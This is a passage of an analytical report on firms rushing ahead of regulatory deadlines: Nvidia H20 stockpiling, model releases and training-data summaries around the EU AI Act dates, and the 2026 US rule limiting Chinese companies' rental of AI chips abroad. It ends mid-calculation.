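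Malaysia's imports were also growing quickly before the rule existed. The same exports from Taiwan rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million in March 2024. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* counted about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity due to be built in Malaysia within a few years, as much as Meta was using to serve all its traffic worldwide at the start of 2024. Those data centres would have needed large shipments of servers in 2025 regardless of the rule.

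Nvidia's accounts do not show a rush by buyers in Tier 2 countries either. The company reports sales by the customer's billing address and lists the United States, Singapore, Taiwan and China separately. Sales to everywhere else were $1.63 billion in the quarter before the deadline, almost the same as a year earlier ($1.65 billion). That group includes India, Malaysia and the Gulf states, but also most of Europe and Japan, so a rise in one place could have been offset by a fall in another.

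Nvidia's sales billed in Singapore, a Tier 2 country, more than doubled to $9 billion. Nvidia said that orders from US-based customers made up over 99 percent of its billings there for export-controlled data-centre chips, and that almost all products billed in Singapore went elsewhere. The increase could include servers that American cloud companies were rushing into Tier 2 countries, but Nvidia did not publish the destinations.

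If customers had bought chips early to get ahead of the rule, they should have needed fewer in the months after the government dropped it, just as American importers needed fewer goods after each vote on China's tariff status. Nvidia's sales did not dip this way. Its billings in Singapore rose further, to $10.1 billion in the quarter from late April to late July. Excluding the H20, Nvidia expected its worldwide sales to grow from about $39.5 billion in the previous quarter to about $45 billion in that one.

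The result of this test makes a large rush less likely, but the test could easily miss a small one. Demand for AI chips was growing so fast that other customers may have bought whatever the early buyers no longer needed. The available evidence shows that some suppliers hurried, but public data do not show that companies in Tier 2 countries ordered earlier than they had planned.

Buyers also had reason to doubt that the rule would ever apply, and those who expected the government to withdraw it would have felt little pressure to hurry. Nvidia had called the rule misguided in January, and Microsoft lobbied in February for more countries to get easy access, according to TechRepublic's *Trump Rescinds Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, Huawei Chip Exports Crackdown Remains*. A month before the deadline, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) urged the new administration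 to change course.

Nvidia wrote in its quarterly filing that the possibility of further export controls had already reduced demand for its products and helped competitors whose chips were less likely to face limits. This is weak evidence, because public companies routinely list such risks and Nvidia did not quantify the effect. But it suggests that some buyers who expect a limit may look for another supplier as well as stock up.

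### What a notice period would have added

Buyers placed the H20 orders solely because they expected restrictions, but without a formal notice period Nvidia ran out of time to fill most of them.

Nvidia's delivery plans give a rough idea of how much a grace period would have let through. The table assumes that Nvidia would have delivered the $2.5 billion evenly from 9 to 27 April, and $8 billion of H20s per quarter after that. It also assumes that all deliveries since late January counted towards the reported $16 billion of orders.

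| Notice from 9 April | Total delivered | Share of $16 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.6 billion | 29% |
| 30 days | $8.1 billion | 50% |
| 60 days | $10.7 billion | 67% |
| 120 days, as in the Diffusion Rule | $16.0 billion | 100% |

If the H20 restrictions had come with the same notice period as the Diffusion Rule, Nvidia could have filled practically every H20 order Chinese companies placed that winter. The figures for shorter notice periods may be too low, because a known deadline would have given Nvidia a reason to ship even faster. If the $8 billion estimate was optimistic, all of these figures may be too high.

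Kress complained that the government had stopped H20 exports without a grace period for Nvidia to sell its inventory. A grace period would probably have prevented most of the $4.5 billion charge. The buyers lost less than the size of their orders suggests, because they had other ways to get computing power. Nikkei Asia's sources said that Chinese companies were looking into buying Nvidia chips outside China and setting up subsidiaries abroad, and that data-centre operators were speeding up their tests of Huawei's chips.

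## Model releases and the cut-off dates of AI laws, 2025 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act gave companies a reason to release new general-purpose AI models before 2 August 2025. Article 111 gives companies until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models that were on the EU market before the 2025 date. Models released on or after 2 August 2025 had to comply at once.

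This date is a good place to look for signs that companies rush out models ahead of regulation, but early releases are much harder to check than chip stockpiling. Nvidia's accounts show how many billions of dollars of H20s it delivered before the limit, and customs offices record when a lithography machine arrives. When a developer brings a launch forward, outsiders can see only the launch date, because companies rarely publish the date they originally planned.

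### What the rules require

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The provider, usually the company that developed the model, must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider normally also has to evaluate the model for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

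None of these rules forbids a launch. A developer that missed the EU's date could still sell its model but had extra work to do. It therefore had less reason to hurry than Chinese companies buying H20 chips, which lost their supply if they missed the deadline.

### When an improved model is still the same model

The value of the exemption depends on how much a company can change a model before it counts as a new one. According to the European Commission, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training, in which it learns general abilities from data. Any later change by the same company, before or after release, produces another version of the same model. The August 2027 deadline covers the model for its whole life.

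Suppose a company finished pre-training a model in June 2025. If it released a rough version in the EU on 1 August and a much better one in December, both would be exempt until August 2027. If it delayed the rough version until 3 August, both would have to comply from release.

According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, another company that modifies the model normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Even then, the company's duties cover only the modification. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that this threshold never applies to the original developer, which can keep training the same model without creating a new one.

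Companies learned this only 15 days before the cut-off, when the Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025. On 1 July, Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) had called it unclear whether the exemption would cover later versions of an exempt model, and urged the Commission to say that it did. Fifteen days was enough time to release an early version of a nearly finished model, but probably not enough to train a frontier model from scratch. The guidelines are also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

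The article shows that lawyers had noticed the exemption and wanted it to be broad, but it is an argument addressed to regulators and gives no evidence that any client released a model early.

### What making the date was worth

The exemption formally lasts two years, but for the first year nobody could fine the companies that did not qualify for it. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, got its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the office spent the preceding year helping companies implement the rules and holding technical discussions with them.

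| Model enters the EU market | Duties begin | Fines become possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| 3 August 2025 | 3 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| 3 August 2026 | 3 August 2026 | 3 August 2026 |

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The Commission could not impose these fines until August 2026, so a company that cared only about fines gained one more year without the risk of a fine by launching before the cut-off.

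Other parts of the rules also affected how much companies gained by releasing models before the cut-off date. Simmons & Simmons warned that private parties could sue over non-compliant models from August 2025, a risk that made the exemption more valuable. But the European Commission invited companies still training models on the cut-off date to explain how and when they would comply. It promised particular consideration to any company that had not yet released a model with systemic risk. A developer that expected the Commission to be patient had little reason to release an unfinished model.

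Even after 2027, providers of exempt models do not have to retrain them or make them unlearn material if that is impossible or would be disproportionately hard. A company worried about copyrighted books in its training data might have valued this more than the two extra years.

### Releases around 2 August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off, as Open Future noted in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). This is the best single piece of evidence against a strong rush to release models before the cut-off, because OpenAI could probably have offered some European customers an early version in July if it had badly wanted the exemption.

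At least two other well-known models seem to have missed the cut-off date. *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the Irish research group AI Accountability Lab, lists models that already need a public training summary but don't appear to have one. The list includes OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which implies that the group considers neither model exempt.

If OpenAI built GPT-5 on the same pre-training run as a model already on sale in the EU, GPT-5 would count as a new version of that model and inherit the exemption, so OpenAI would have had no reason to hurry. The AI Accountability Lab does not list GPT-5 among the models with a summary or among those missing one. In early 2026, the Commission was still assessing whether newer models had immediate duties, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. The launch date is therefore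 evidence against a rush only if OpenAI expected the Commission to treat GPT-5 as a new model.

Counting releases before and after the cut-off date would reveal a rush only if it was large. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, companies usually announced roughly two models a month trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in 2024. With so few, the monthly number varies a lot by chance. The table compares a normal month with one in which a rush doubles the average to four, assuming that companies choose their dates independently (a Poisson distribution).

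| Large models released in the month before the cut-off | Chance in a normal month | Chance if a rush doubles the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 32% | 76% |
| 4 or more | 14% | 57% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 37% |
| 6 or more | 2% | 21% |

A researcher who wanted to be fairly sure of a rush would look for at least five releases in a month, since only 5 percent of normal months have that many. But even if a rush doubled the release rate, almost two months out of three would have fewer than five. Companies also often time their releases to answer a competitor's, so launches are less independent than in the table's calculations. Clusters are therefore more common in ordinary months, and a count is even less informative than the table indicates.

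Even a clear cluster of releases in July would not prove that companies were racing to beat the cut-off date, because they also hurry to beat rivals, to have something to show investors or to start earning money from a finished model. An August launch does not prove that a company ignored the date either, since it may have tried to finish in July and failed.

Comparing launch dates in different places would be a better test. A developer that hurried because of EU law would have launched in Europe unusually early compared with the United States, where the date had no legal effect. A developer reacting to a competitor would have sped up both launches. Rough versions released in late July and replaced within weeks would be another sign, because the exemption gave developers a reason to do this. Internal schedules would be better evidence than either, but companies seldom publish them.

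### The hurry to publish training summaries

The clearest response to a date in the AI Act involved documents rather than models. Providers must publish a summary of a new model's training data by the day the model enters the EU market. In December 2025, Open Future found no meaningful summaries for the latest models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral, although all three had signed a code of practice that included this duty. Open Future suggested that the companies were delaying until enforcement began. OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none by March 2026, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press.

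OpenAI then produced several training-content summaries within days of the enforcement date. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before fines became possible, and lists 11 December 2025 as the day the model entered the EU market. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July.

| Model | Entered the EU market | Date of the summary | Delay |
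|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 30 July 2026 | 231 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 29 July 2026 | 97 days |

Once fines were possible, OpenAI prepared the training-content summary for its next flagship model on time. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September 2026, and the company began releasing the model the next day, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*.

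Other companies hurried too. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 7 August 2026) reported that many more providers had published summaries in time for enforcement. MiniMax was the only Chinese company among them. The lab later raised its count to 80 summaries, including some from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, with 46 still missing. Part of the increase comes from new models and further searching, since the researchers had found many of the documents hard to locate.

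These companies seem to have paid more attention to the date when fines became possible than to the date when their duties began. They are therefore less likely to have rearranged launches around August 2025, since several of them did not fulfil the duties they would have avoided anyway. However, the evidence covers only one duty, which takes fairly little work to fulfil. Evaluating a model for serious risks takes more work, and companies may have treated that duty differently.

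The start of enforcement gave developers no comparable reason to bring releases forward. The Commission had said it would fine any provider that was not fully compliant on 2 August 2026. A model launched in July 2026 got no exemption, and its developer gained at most a few weeks without the risk of a fine. The Commission began using its new powers in August. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

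### High-risk systems and the marking of AI output

The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants or assess credit, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before that date. The amendment moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, and the date for systems built into products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

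Unlike general-purpose models, high-risk systems that are on the market before the rules apply stay exempt under Article 111, with no end date, until someone significantly changes their design. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that wants this exemption needs a product it can leave largely unchanged for years, so a rough early version is of little use. Once the rules apply, the company has a reason to keep an old design even if a new one would be safer or more accurate.

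By postponing the rules, the EU gave companies 16 more months to put exempt stand-alone systems on the market. A recruitment system launched in November 2027 can stay outside the rules as long as its design remains much the same, whereas under the original timetable it would have had to comply from the start. The owners in the coal example likewise used a delay to sell more untaxed coal. The postponement also penalises companies that prepared on time, because a firm that finished its compliance work by July 2026 had paid for it well over a year before it needed to.

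The European Parliament and national ministers formally adopted the amendment in June, which gave companies some warning of the change. Anyone planning a launch in spring 2026 still had to guess which date would apply. A company that expected a postponement had less reason to rush a product out or to comply early.

The amendment also created a short exemption from the duty to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that others can recognise them as artificial. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to comply, while providers of newer systems must comply at once. Launching early therefore delayed this one duty by at most four months. The law firm Freshfields reminded companies that the Act's other transparency duties still applied from 2 August.

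### US state laws and testing before release

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier-model laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models; Law Takes Effect January 1, 2027*.

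A developer does not necessarily gain by releasing a model just before an AI law takes effect. If the law requires developers to report incidents for as long as they offer a model, that duty also covers models released earlier, unless the law exempts them. Developers have more to gain from an early release when a duty is tied to the launch, such as publishing a document on the day a model comes out. When a company releases a model shortly before such a law takes effect, the first thing to check is whether the earlier date exempted it from any duty.

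Compulsory testing before release could create a much stronger reason to hurry, because it can delay the launch itself. For example, if testing took six weeks and applied to any model launched after 1 January, a company that expected to finish its model on 15 January could not launch it until the end of February. If the company cut two weeks of work and launched on 31 December, it would gain about eight weeks.

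A voluntary testing scheme gives a developer little reason to rush out a model before the scheme begins, since the developer can decline the tests. Under the 2026 US framework for pre-release testing, too, a rush depends more on whether developers can launch without the tests than on when the framework begins.

### Complying early and staying out

Some developers have complied with rules before they had to. Microsoft has published training summaries for several old models, including Phi-1 and Phi-2, which it released in 2023. Those models are exempt until August 2027, so the company acted many months early. Doing so probably took little work, because the models are small and Microsoft was preparing summaries for newer ones anyway.

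OpenAI prepared for the marking rules before the December 2026 date. Its *EU AI Act*, a help page for customers, describes image and audio output that comes with hidden watermarks or information about its origin, and text watermarking that business customers can switch on. This is weaker evidence of early compliance than it seems, because the duty already applied to systems launched since August, and building one marking tool for all products is simpler than leaving the older ones out.

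China's new rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. That month, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that the two companies planned to withdraw such agents in response. A year earlier, both had been among the most eager buyers of H20 chips. They probably responded differently because a chip bought before a limit keeps working afterwards, whereas a company cannot store up conversations with an AI agent, and an agent still running when the rules begin may break them.

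A developer can also keep a model out of the EU. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that under the Commission's guidelines, a company outside the EU can avoid provider duties there if it clearly excludes the EU market. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe, that company becomes the provider. The firm describes this as a possible opening for developers that want to avoid the duties in one region. Its advice, like the argument about modified models, describes an option and does not show that any developer has used it.

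A company may hold a product back from Europe because of the AI Act, but also because of privacy or competition law. Customers can at least see that the product is missing, and a company that disables a feature usually has to tell its users. A company that moves a launch from September to July has no reason to tell anyone about the change, so public information is likely to miss more rushed launches than withdrawals.

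## The limits on H200 chips and rented computing, 2026

In early January 2026 the Chinese government asked some of the country's technology companies to stop ordering Nvidia's H200 chip. It had not yet decided whether to allow the purchases and wanted to discourage stockpiling in the meantime, according to a report by The Information relayed in RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*. When Chinese companies hurried to buy chips in 2023 and 2025, it was the US government, not their own, that cut them off.

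### Beijing halts the H200 orders

In late 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China, on condition that the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported that Chinese regulators then met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s they expected to need. The regulators were considering import limits that would depend on how much each company bought from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei.

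The companies therefore had two reasons to order at once. Washington could withdraw its approval, as it had stopped H20 sales, and Beijing could cap their purchases. But large early orders would have weakened a Chinese cap, because a company with a year's supply of H200s has little need for Chinese chips during that year.

Companies had no notice period in which to stock up before the request to halt orders. The request also had to reach only a few buyers. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had placed roughly three-quarters of the reported H20 orders in early 2025.

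There is no public count of the H200 orders the companies held back. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026, less than half of the $5.5 billion it billed to Chinese customers in the quarter when the H20 sales stopped. Sales may have been low because Chinese buyers held back, but Nvidia also needed US licences for the H200, and in January the US government had set no timetable for granting them.

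By mid-November Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, so companies still waiting for Beijing's permission had lost their chance to stockpile them legally.

### Renting chips abroad

A company that cannot import a chip may still be able to rent one. For example, a data centre in Malaysia buys servers with Nvidia chips, and a Chinese developer sends its code and data there over the internet. The developer trains its model on those chips, and only the finished model goes to China.

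US rules seemed to let Chinese companies rent restricted chips in data centres abroad that other companies owned. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and in May 2026 BIS issued guidance on Chinese-owned subsidiaries abroad. The licence requirement therefore applied even to chips for a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia.

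Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened, according to the National Law Review (2026). Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle to lease 100,000 processors in Southeast Asia, and ByteDance and Alibaba are pursuing similar leases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. The same article puts the 2026 supply of Chinese companies' own AI chips at up to 3.5 million and demand at far more than 5 million.

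The Remote Access Security Act was meant to close this gap. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled technology through the internet or cloud services (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not acted on it by November. Companies in the rental business therefore had ten months' warning that their trade might become illegal.

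Nvidia and lenders became more careful during that time. Nvidia told its cloud partners orally that at least 51 percent of their services had to go to non-Chinese firms, but it applied the quota only to new leases. In the months before November, lenders asked for termination fees, higher upfront payments and early repayment on loans for chips that Chinese customers would use, according to The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’*.

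A lender that finances a data centre, like an investor in a coal plant, earns its money back over several years and has little to gain from hurrying. The Chinese renters had more to gain because they needed the computing power right away.

### The rush of November

On 8 November 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, admitted to an extramarital affair. According to the New York Times, the affair was with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities were investigating on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips to China. The newspaper also reported that US officials believed she worked for Chinese intelligence. Reuters could not verify this claim. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it unfounded and an attempt to smear Beijing, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Megaspeed denies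 diverting chips illegally.

The allegation made new restrictions more likely whether or not it was true. The next day, American politicians from both parties cited the scandal in calling for several bills on chip exports. Huang resigned that week but returned after 11 days.

On 12 November Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips outside China because they feared that the spy scandal would lead to new limits. The Business Times carried the report, which cited three unnamed people, as *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026). According to the report, a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to lock in capacity, some companies had contacted data-centre operators about reserving it, and smaller AI developers were considering doing the same. Two of the people also said, according to Hindustan Times, that traders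 inside China had started to stockpile smuggled Nvidia chips because buyers expected a crackdown on smuggling.

This is evidence that the companies wanted to hurry, but much weaker evidence that they managed to. The report describes discussions and enquiries but mentions no signed contract or number of chips. BIS released its rule within four days.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | The House passes the Remote Access Security Act |
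| 8 November | Huang makes his statement |
| 12 November | Reuters reports the rush for capacity abroad |
| 15–16 November | BIS releases its rule |
| 19 November | The rule takes effect |
| 19 December | The 30 days for shipments already under way end |
| 17 February 2027 | The 90 days for existing data centres end |

The official notice period was three or four days, but companies that had followed the bill in Congress could have begun preparing in January.

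The rule runs to 132 pages, so officials had almost certainly started work on it before the scandal. BIS (2026) unusually announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue it at all. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reported that the Treasury Secretary had accused the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, of acting too late against Megaspeed. The scandal may therefore have settled an argument inside the government more than it produced a new policy.

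### What the rule restricts

The main part of the rule limits what data centres outside the United States may do with American AI chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows a data centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The same limit covers companies from Macau and other places under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

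Total processing performance is the kind of score that BIS applied to single chips in its 2022 rule. BIS now adds up the scores of all the chips that the restricted companies can use. An H100 scores 15,832, so a data centre passes the threshold at

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The National Law Review made this calculation for several chips:

| Chip | Score per chip | Chips needed to pass the threshold |
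|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Tencent's lease of 100,000 processors would be more than 130 times the threshold even if they were all H100s, and further above it if any were newer chips.

A Chinese developer that stays below the threshold can still rent enough computing to run models for customers or train small ones, but a rough calculation suggests that training would take far too long for it to keep up with the leading developers. The H100's score corresponds to about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If the chips run at 40 percent of that speed during training, a cluster of 758 would need almost 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU normally requires a developer to evaluate a model for serious risks. A cluster of 8,000 would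 need about five weeks.

The rule also makes it harder to avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster into small ones. Ten data centres with 700 H100s each count as one with 7,000 if they share their work. Chinese companies cannot avoid the limit by renting through a middleman either. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that it covers computing that someone else uses to train or supply models for them. Suppliers have to ask data centres for information about their customers. If a supplier ships to a data centre that refuses, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a violation.

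The rule has two notable gaps. Data centres that use the chips only to recommend products or content, as online shops do, can stay exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement. The National Law Review notes that the rule as written also does not cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them.

A separate part of the rule now requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers smugglers likely to divert chips in these countries. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt, though their suppliers must report every month.

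The rule's savings clause let suppliers complete shipments that were already on their way on 19 November if they did so within 30 days. Data centres that already gave Chinese companies access above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence to continue. Those that do not get one may "face future export restrictions."

### The dispute over existing rentals

BIS also claims that some rentals were already illegal. Its October 2023 rule required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. BIS now reads those words as covering any data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power, and it has told companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

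Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable, and the National Law Review mocks the idea that a ban had existed all along without anyone noticing. The 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests it thought it needed a new law to control rentals.

A defender of BIS could reply that the older opinions dealt with renting out computing power, which is a service. Shipping chips to Malaysia is exporting goods, and BIS has always been able to attach conditions to that. But this argument is stronger for chips ordered on behalf of a particular Chinese customer than for chips in a data centre that found its Chinese customers later.

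If a court accepted BIS's reading, companies that rushed to reserve capacity before November would have gained little protection, at least where Chinese customers used most of a data centre. Nvidia's quota matches the older test but is much looser than the new one. It would let a data centre with 10,000 H100s rent 4,900 of them to Chinese firms, more than six times the new threshold.

### Chips without customers

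Within days of the announcement, sellers were offering an unusually large number of Nvidia chips, including thousands of B300s. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, relays a CNBC report based on accounts from three people. One of them, Jack Duhamel, who runs the AI hardware marketplace GPU Mart, said the surge came directly from the rule and that one seller had given it as the reason for selling. The other two said the chips were meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies.

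Operators in Asia also tried to rent their spare capacity to American customers. Mint cites an index by the company Liquid Compute, in which the price of renting a B300 fell about 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour in late October to $7.19 on 24 November. The rule may not explain the whole fall, because the October price predates the scandal and investors had also been selling shares in AI companies that autumn.

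A 7 percent drop is easy to bear for an operator that finds a new customer. It amounts to 53 cents an hour, or about $4,600 a year for a chip that is always in use and would otherwise have earned almost $68,000. An operator that finds no new customer loses all of that income. Nvidia expected its results to stay strong because demand for its chips far exceeded supply. But before the rule, a group in Singapore had told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the United States.

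Nvidia chips became no easier to get inside China. A B300 server that cost about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold there for $2.8 million in October. In late November sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, according to Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. These figures can't establish how much prices rose, because the first is a single reported sale and the second is the highest asking price a month later. But the price gap between China and the rest of the world stayed very wide while computing rents abroad were falling.

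The rule also affected data centres that operators had not yet built or equipped. Data-centre companies in the Asia-Pacific region had borrowed about $49 billion since 2023, often using their customers' contracts to secure the loans. NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs* describes several loans that ran into trouble:

| Borrower | Loan | Chinese customer | Reported response |
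|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Some lenders delayed their decision |
| Aolani | $480 million | ByteDance | Several banks were reassessing the loan |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | Alibaba | One bank declined, others asked more questions |
| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Tencent | At least one fund declined |

Together these loans come to almost $7.8 billion, most of it for one borrower. The reports describe delays and individual refusals, and any of the loans could still go ahead. By early December, lenders increasingly wanted proof of US export licences before letting borrowers draw on loans to buy chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026).

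Analysts at S&P Global Ratings expected lenders and operators to stay cautious even if the government withdrew the rule immediately. Lenders had known for years that Chinese customers might lose access, but had mostly kept lending. Stan adds that Nvidia reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

### Why a limit on use can strand capacity

A limit on purchases does not affect chips a company already has. The H20s that reached ByteDance before April 2025 kept working in its data centres after the US government stopped further sales. A limit on use, however, can make rented capacity worthless to the company that secured it in advance, because the chips belong to someone else and are in a country where the supplier and the operator have reason to obey American rules.

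The two rushes of November 2026 left buyers in different positions. A trader who hid B300s in a Shenzhen warehouse still had them after 19 November, and the new rule probably made them more valuable. But a cloud provider that reserved the same chips in Malaysia might never get to use them.

The buyer's rule can include this risk. In the earlier example, with a surplus of 60 and a cost of 15 for buying early, the threshold was a 25 percent chance of a limit. A rental contract signed early protects the surplus only if the government lets it continue after the limit. If g is the chance of that, signing early is worthwhile when

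p × g × s > h

where p is again the chance of the limit, s the surplus and h the cost of acting early. If the contract has an even chance of surviving, the threshold doubles to 15/(0.5 × 60), or 50 percent. A renter who has paid part of the price in advance may also lose that money when the contract ends. The table shows how likely the limit must be before signing early makes sense, with the same illustrative numbers:

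| Chance that the contract survives the limit | No prepayment lost | Prepayment of 20 lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 25% |
| 75% | 33% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

The companies that sought capacity in November may still have acted sensibly. Nvidia's quota had exempted existing leases, so they may have hoped that a government rule would too. Many of them also needed the computing power immediately, so they had little to lose by acting early.

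Companies that rent chips can also use the time before a limit to train a model and download it, and they would still have the model after a later rule on data centres. Under the assumptions used above, 8,000 H100s could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in the 90-day transition period, enough for a large training run. The period applies to data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold, so a company that had only reserved capacity for the spring would probably not benefit. There is no public evidence that Chinese developers have sped up their training ahead of a limit.

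Other customers can use the chips in a rented data centre if the intended user loses access. If a data centre in Malaysia bought B300s early for a Chinese customer, an American company may end up renting them, and the early purchase then adds to the computing power available outside China. An H20 stockpile in Beijing adds to computing power inside China instead, because it stays with the companies that the US government wanted to restrict.

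A limit on use, however, requires someone to check who is renting the chips for as long as they run, whereas a limit on purchases only requires the government to stop a shipment once. A separate National Law Review article (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if a data centre later changes what it uses them for. BIS can threaten a foreign operator with the loss of future chips, but this matters much less to an operator that already has all the chips it needs than to one that wants to expand.

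On 30 November Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track their location. Location data helps against smuggling, but it doesn't show whether a chip in Malaysia is being rented by a Malaysian or a Chinese company.

### The bills before Congress in December

In early December congressional leaders agreed to add three more chip bills to the annual defence act. Neither chamber had yet held its final vote, but Congress has passed that act every year for half a century, so companies had good reason to expect the new limits.

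One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, for at least 18 months. US rules already keep those chips out of China, so Chinese companies would have little new to buy before the ban took effect. The bill's provisions on remote access would put a limit like the November rule into law and could resolve some of the doubts about BIS's authority. The second, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.

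The Match Act is more likely to lead to stockpiling. It concerns chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. Eastland reports that US officials would negotiate with allied governments before the United States imposed the controls on its own. Chinese chipmakers could keep buying the affected machines during those talks, as they did for most of 2023. ASML already expected about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

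## How long the stockpiles lasted and what they changed

Buying early postpones the effect of a limit for as long as the extra chips last, and a short sum gives a first estimate of the delay. Let u be the number of new chips that buyers normally install each month, e the extra chips they can get each month once they expect a limit, and L the notice period in months. On the day the limit applies, buyers have eL chips in reserve. At their normal pace these last for

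eL/u months

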